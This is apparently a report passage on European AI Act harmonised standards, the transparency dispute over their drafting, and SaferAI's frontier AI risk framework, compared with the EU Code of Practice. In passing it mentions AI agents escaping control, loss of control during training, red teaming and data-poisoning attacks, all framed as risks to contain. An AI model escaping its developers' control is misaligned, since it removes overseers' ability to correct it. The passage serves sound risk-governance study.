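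The 2026 draft is less quantitative than Campos called for in his essay. He wanted thresholds expressed as likelihoods, but the draft sets no level and doesn't require a numerical scale of severity. Criteria come early in the contents list, which suggests that a provider should set them before it sees its test results, but the order of the headings doesn't prove that this is required. The draft also mostly leaves out the severe dangers from general-purpose models.

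The similarities are weak evidence of SaferAI's influence, because a committee without anyone from SaferAI could have produced the same text. The sentence that best matches Campos's demands requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't fix the levels. It is almost identical to a sentence in the scope of ISO 14971, with AI providers in place of manufacturers. Article 9 already required much of the rest, and the Commission's research centre had pressed for a product-safety approach.

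The gaps are equally weak evidence. SaferAI's experts may have argued for numerical limits and lost, or they may have agreed that a standard for every sector shouldn't contain any. James Gealy's role as project co-lead doesn't settle the question either, since a co-lead also has to write down compromises he would not have chosen.

The minutes and comments might answer the question, but outsiders can't get them. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which wrote this draft. The Commission replied that the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing whom the experts worked for. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards that February,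 so the Commission could follow the drafting closely without holding records that the public could request.

Corporate Europe Observatory took this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the working groups' minutes published, and consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission answered that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity and that it cannot interfere with the technical content. The complaint had some force. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* pointed out that the people drafting these standards make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights, in addition to their technical work.

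In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to push the standards bodies towards more transparent procedures and suggested ways to do so. She cannot force the bodies to publish minutes and affiliations, but if they did, it would be much easier to judge the part that SaferAI and the large technology companies played in the standard.

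### After the enquiry

The enquiry ballot was due to last twelve weeks, according to the Serbian standards institute ISS's *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026), so it should have ended about 30 July. The public had less time to comment because national committees need to agree on their position before they vote. Sweden stopped taking comments on 1 July, according to SIS's *prEN 18228* (2026), and Finland on 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026). DIN consulted on its German and English edition from 11 September to 11 November, which looks too late to have shaped Germany's vote.

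No result was public in early December. If the national bodies approved the draft, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote under their October 2025 measures. If they rejected it, the working group has to revise the text and win a formal vote.

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, failed its enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft drew 1,288 comments and fell short on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. The working group scheduled five days of meetings in London in March to deal with disputed comments, and CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* later reported that the revised text was out for formal vote. By July the standard was on Luxembourg's list of published standards. On 19 October the Commission announced its citation in the Official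 Journal, which made it the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The announcement came about nine months after the enquiry closed, so a failed enquiry need not delay a standard for years.

iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18228, after the earlier target of late 2026. The same page lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for the enquiry stage, but the enquiry opened almost fifteen months later.

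Partly because the standards were missing, EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted at the end of May 2026. Under the new timetable in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the completion of the standards, but the adopted dates are fixed, so the duties begin even if prEN 18228 is late again.

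EN 18286 needed at least two and a half months to go from publication to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be cited in mid-June 2027 at the earliest, less than six months before the company with the CV-screening tool has to comply. The company could start adapting to the published text in March, but until the standard is cited, it wouldn't know whether following that text brings a presumption of conformity.

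## How the standards work and SaferAI's own methods are related

In February 2025, while JTC 21 was still drafting the European standard, SaferAI published its own method for a different kind of AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers of these models could keep risk below a level fixed in advance. It turns the criticisms in Campos's 2023 essay into a procedure.

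### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

The developer first identifies risks by taking known ones from the literature, leaving one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. To find unlisted risks, its staff and outsiders do open-ended red teaming, which means probing the model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that accept very long inputs. Such a model could help with a biological weapon by using documents the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. The developer then writes out, step by step, how each serious risk could lead to harm, so that experts can estimate the probability of each step.

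Next, the developer sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance gives the probability, over a year, of harm of a given severity, measured for example in money. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful event in words and limit its probability. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as the American aviation regulator does by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do this for AI, Campos and colleagues think developers should set their own tolerance and consult the public.

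Nobody can measure the yearly probability of a disaster directly, so the developer measures two kinds of indicator instead. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills, tracks the danger. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. The developer sets their thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another.

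The numbers in this example are invented. A developer accepts at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model for a cyberattack that causes more than $500 million in damage. Experts expect 50 criminal groups a year to try such an attack and estimate how likely each is to succeed if the model helps it freely.

| Model's score on the hacking test | Chance that one group succeeds with the model's full help | Expected attacks per year without safeguards | Share of groups that safeguards must stop |
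|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02% | 0.01 | None |
| 60% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.5 | 98% |

At a score of 40%, the 50 groups together have about a 1% chance of success, so the developer needs no safeguards against this risk. At 60%, their chance is about 10%, so the safeguards have to stop 45 of the 50 groups. The remaining five have a 0.2% chance each, or about 1% in total. The developer can therefore write down a rule before training that a model scoring 60% needs safeguards that stop at least 90% of the groups.

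Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and strength of safeguards) determine the third. If the best available safeguards stop 95% of groups, a model that scores 80% would carry a risk of about 2.5% per year, and the developer would have to halt development until it had better safeguards. Campos and colleagues write that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice developers mostly have to control risk through the capabilities they build.

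The weak point is the experts' estimates. If they estimate that 50 groups will try and 200 do, a developer that follows the rule exactly runs a risk of about 4% without knowing it. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given pair of thresholds keeps risk below the tolerance. Their example, which they label as fictional, links a score of 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench to a particular level of security against theft of the model.

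Risk treatment means putting the safeguards in place. Containment measures stop people from stealing the model, or an AI agent from escaping control. Deployment measures, such as filters and checks on customers, make misuse and accidents less likely. For very capable models, the developer also needs "assurance processes", the paper's term for processes that give positive evidence that a model able to cause great harm won't do so. In early 2025, no such process offered strong guarantees for large language models.

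The last part is governance. A senior manager owns each risk, while a chief risk officer advises and challenges the managers but makes no risk decisions. The board supervises them all, and independent auditors check whether the process works. Campos and colleagues want most of the preparation done before the final training run, because good security takes a long time to build and a company with a release date is under pressure to compromise.

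### How the European draft differs

The European draft goes through similar stages, as the preview from iTeh Standards shows, but it often asks for something different at each.

| Stage | SaferAI's framework | European draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The most capable general-purpose models | AI systems with an intended purpose |
| Finding risks | Literature, open-ended red teaming, step-by-step scenarios | Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, hazards and risk scenarios |
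| Acceptable risk | A tolerance that includes a numerical probability | Objective criteria that the provider chooses |
| Estimating risk | Probabilities for each step, tied to measurable indicators | Probability and severity of harm, with no need for a numerical severity |
| Reducing risk | Safeguards that meet a threshold set in advance | A hierarchy of control measures, then a judgement on residual risk |
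| Governance | Risk owners, chief risk officer, board, auditors | Management responsibilities, competent staff, a plan and a file |
| Timing | Mostly before the final training run | Throughout the life cycle |

Most of the differences come from what the standards and SaferAI's methods each cover. A company that sells a CV-screening tool knows what the tool is for and can work out whom it might harm. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with the model, so the developer measures what it can do and treats that as a sign of danger. Hallensleben made the same distinction in his slides, placing the JTC 21 standards late in the value chain and the Code of Practice early.

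When thresholds or criteria need to be set also depends on the kind of AI being assessed. Campos and colleagues consider the possibility that developers could lose control of a model during training, in which case thresholds set afterwards might come too late. A CV-screening tool doesn't harm applicants until an employer uses it, so setting criteria before testing is early enough.

The two methods treat numerical limits more similarly than the table suggests. A provider following the European draft could set a maximum gap between age groups in wrongful rejections. This limit would work much like a risk tolerance, and the measured gap would be its risk indicator. But the draft also allows vaguer criteria. Both texts relate acceptable risk to what society accepts and then leave the decision to the company. SaferAI's paper presents this as a stopgap until regulators take over, while the European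 draft treats it as the normal arrangement.

### Did the committee work shape the method?

The dates make it plausible, since Campos had been working in the standards bodies, partly with large language models in mind, for about two years when the paper appeared.

The paper offers little evidence of a link to the standards work. It cites ISO/IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques, for its description of risk identification. It mentions ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, as texts that people could draw on. The reference list contains no JTC 21 document and omits ISO 14971 and Guide 51, the product-safety texts behind much of the European draft. Gealy is not one of the six authors. When Campos described the framework in his August 2025 talk, he called it an attempt to "meld" frontier AI practices with risk management and did not mention the committees.

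Older risk-management practice explains the similarities at least as well. Campos and colleagues take five common steps from Raz and Hillson's 2005 review of risk-management standards. Their scenario techniques come from nuclear power and aviation, and much of the governance part comes from finance and the rules for listed companies. Campos had already used nuclear safety and ISO 31000 in 2023. In his talk, he said chemical plants, aviation and nuclear power had all converged on the same general steps. If he is right, two groups that know these older methods would produce similar stages without copying each other.

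SaferAI could also draw on the experience of Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the paper, who had worked on risk management for more than ten years, according to Manifund.

An unusual idea that both texts share and the older literature lacks would be stronger evidence, but there is no obvious candidate. The European draft has no heading for paired indicators, and the framework doesn't use the draft's chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. The paper can't have been the starting point for the standard, since by September 2024 JTC 21 had chosen to write its own European text. Working beside risk managers from other industries probably influenced how Campos thought, as his essay suggests, but there is no sign that the committees supplied the distinctive parts of the method.

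### The Oxford comparison

The connection is much clearer in the October 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 23 authors include Gealy, who is listed second, Campos and Daniel Kossack, all from SaferAI. The memo compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and uses Guide 51 and ISO 14971 where they add something. It covers six stages, from the overall management system to risk treatment, and makes recommendations for future standards at each. It compares documents and does not investigate the companies' internal practices.

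They found useful practices in the companies' frameworks that general risk-management standards rarely contain. Some companies run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous capability and do a full evaluation only if they find them. Several have outsiders test their models, and some have channels for reporting serious incidents. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and the existing ones predate general-purpose AI.

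The frameworks were weaker on the reasoning behind their thresholds. Most didn't define risk, and companies seldom explained why they had chosen their thresholds or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. It was also unclear whether the same level meant the same amount of risk in different areas, such as biological weapons and automated AI research. The paper recommends that future standards tie thresholds explicitly to severity and likelihood, and that companies judge risk both before and after applying safeguards, as Guide 51 requires.

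The memo repeats Campos's 2023 complaint about thresholds but supports it with the product-safety texts missing from the February paper. It also cites that paper several times, including for the aviation figure. People who work on both the European standard and SaferAI's research clearly drew on both in the memo, although 20 of its 23 authors came from elsewhere.

Campos and Gealy had already worked together on an Oxford memo that June. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm and specifying in advance which safeguards each category needs. The product-safety approach has since appeared elsewhere in frontier AI research. Like Guide 51, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, which excludes transferring the risk to somebody else.

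### The Code of Practice

SaferAI's framework resembles the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models more closely than it does the JTC 21 draft. Under the Code, as Campos described it, companies have to develop risk scenarios, estimate the risks and decide whether they are acceptable before releasing a model. They also have to make an executive responsible for each risk and set up an internal audit function. They must address four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

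Campos said the Code had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework. SaferAI was involved in the Code, according to Manifund, but so were METR, the research organisation RAND and all the Western frontier developers. As with the European standard, the resemblance between the Code and the framework doesn't show who contributed what. The framework also recommends protection for whistleblowers, which was in three drafts of the Code but disappeared from the fourth. Campos suspected pressure from companies but wasn't sure.

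The Code goes further towards numerical risk estimates than the JTC 21 draft does. Companies may start with rough ranges, such as a 1% to 10% chance that somebody misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. Campos thought some companies already made such estimates privately but avoided publishing them because the numbers looked bad. He expected the estimates to reach the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but probably not the public.

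New research may also reach companies faster through the Code than through the standard. Campos thought that if a method was good enough to count as state of the art, the AI Office might ask developers to adopt it within eight to twelve months. JTC 21 defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, so a new method would first have to become common.

### Ratings and risk models

SaferAI also uses its framework to grade companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) turned the framework into weighted criteria and applied them to twelve developers' published policies. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

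The results also suggest that some of SaferAI's demands are hard to meet in practice. A company copying the best practices would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still be under development. If so, SaferAI is grading companies partly on work that nobody yet knows how to do well.

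A low rating means that a company's written policy is far from SaferAI's idea of a good one, but the company may do more in practice than it has written down. SaferAI also advises companies and co-wrote the framework of one AI developer, G42, which could create a conflict of interest when it rates companies. Outsiders can more easily check SaferAI's criticism of the policies' wording. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which weakens the commitment much as "should" can weaken a duty in a standard.

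SaferAI is trying to improve the analysis, mainly by modelling how AI could help with cyberattacks. Z/Yen's podcast announcement mentions SaferAI's work on models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and on benchmark saturation, which happens when models score so highly that a test can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation is a problem for the framework because the test can't show whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than the last one.

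### Testing standards and a small team

Gealy also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an international technical specification for testing generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text. Singapore proposed it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and experts considered it at an ISO/IEC meeting there in April 2026. ISO lists it as a registered project for which a working group has prepared a draft.

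The specification covers benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria fixed beforehand, and red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses more freely. SaferAI's framework relies on both, using benchmarks as risk indicators and open-ended red teaming to find new risks. But BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* proposes a qualitative document that doesn't set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. The document would make tests more consistent, but it wouldn't establish how a score translates into a probability of harm. It also leaves out some technical attacks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

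A standard for frontier risks themselves may come from the United States. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites people to help write one that would cover biological and cyber threats. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports the project. The announcement doesn't mention SaferAI.

By May 2026, Gealy was also leading a preliminary ISO/IEC project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, and he had contributed to a reporting framework for the G7. The funder Adam Gleave had worried about this kind of spread in 2025, though he considered standards, ratings and policy advice complementary. The reuse of one framework for research and ratings supports that view. SaferAI told him it would explore a narrower focus over the following six months, but a year later its head of standards still had at least three standards projects.
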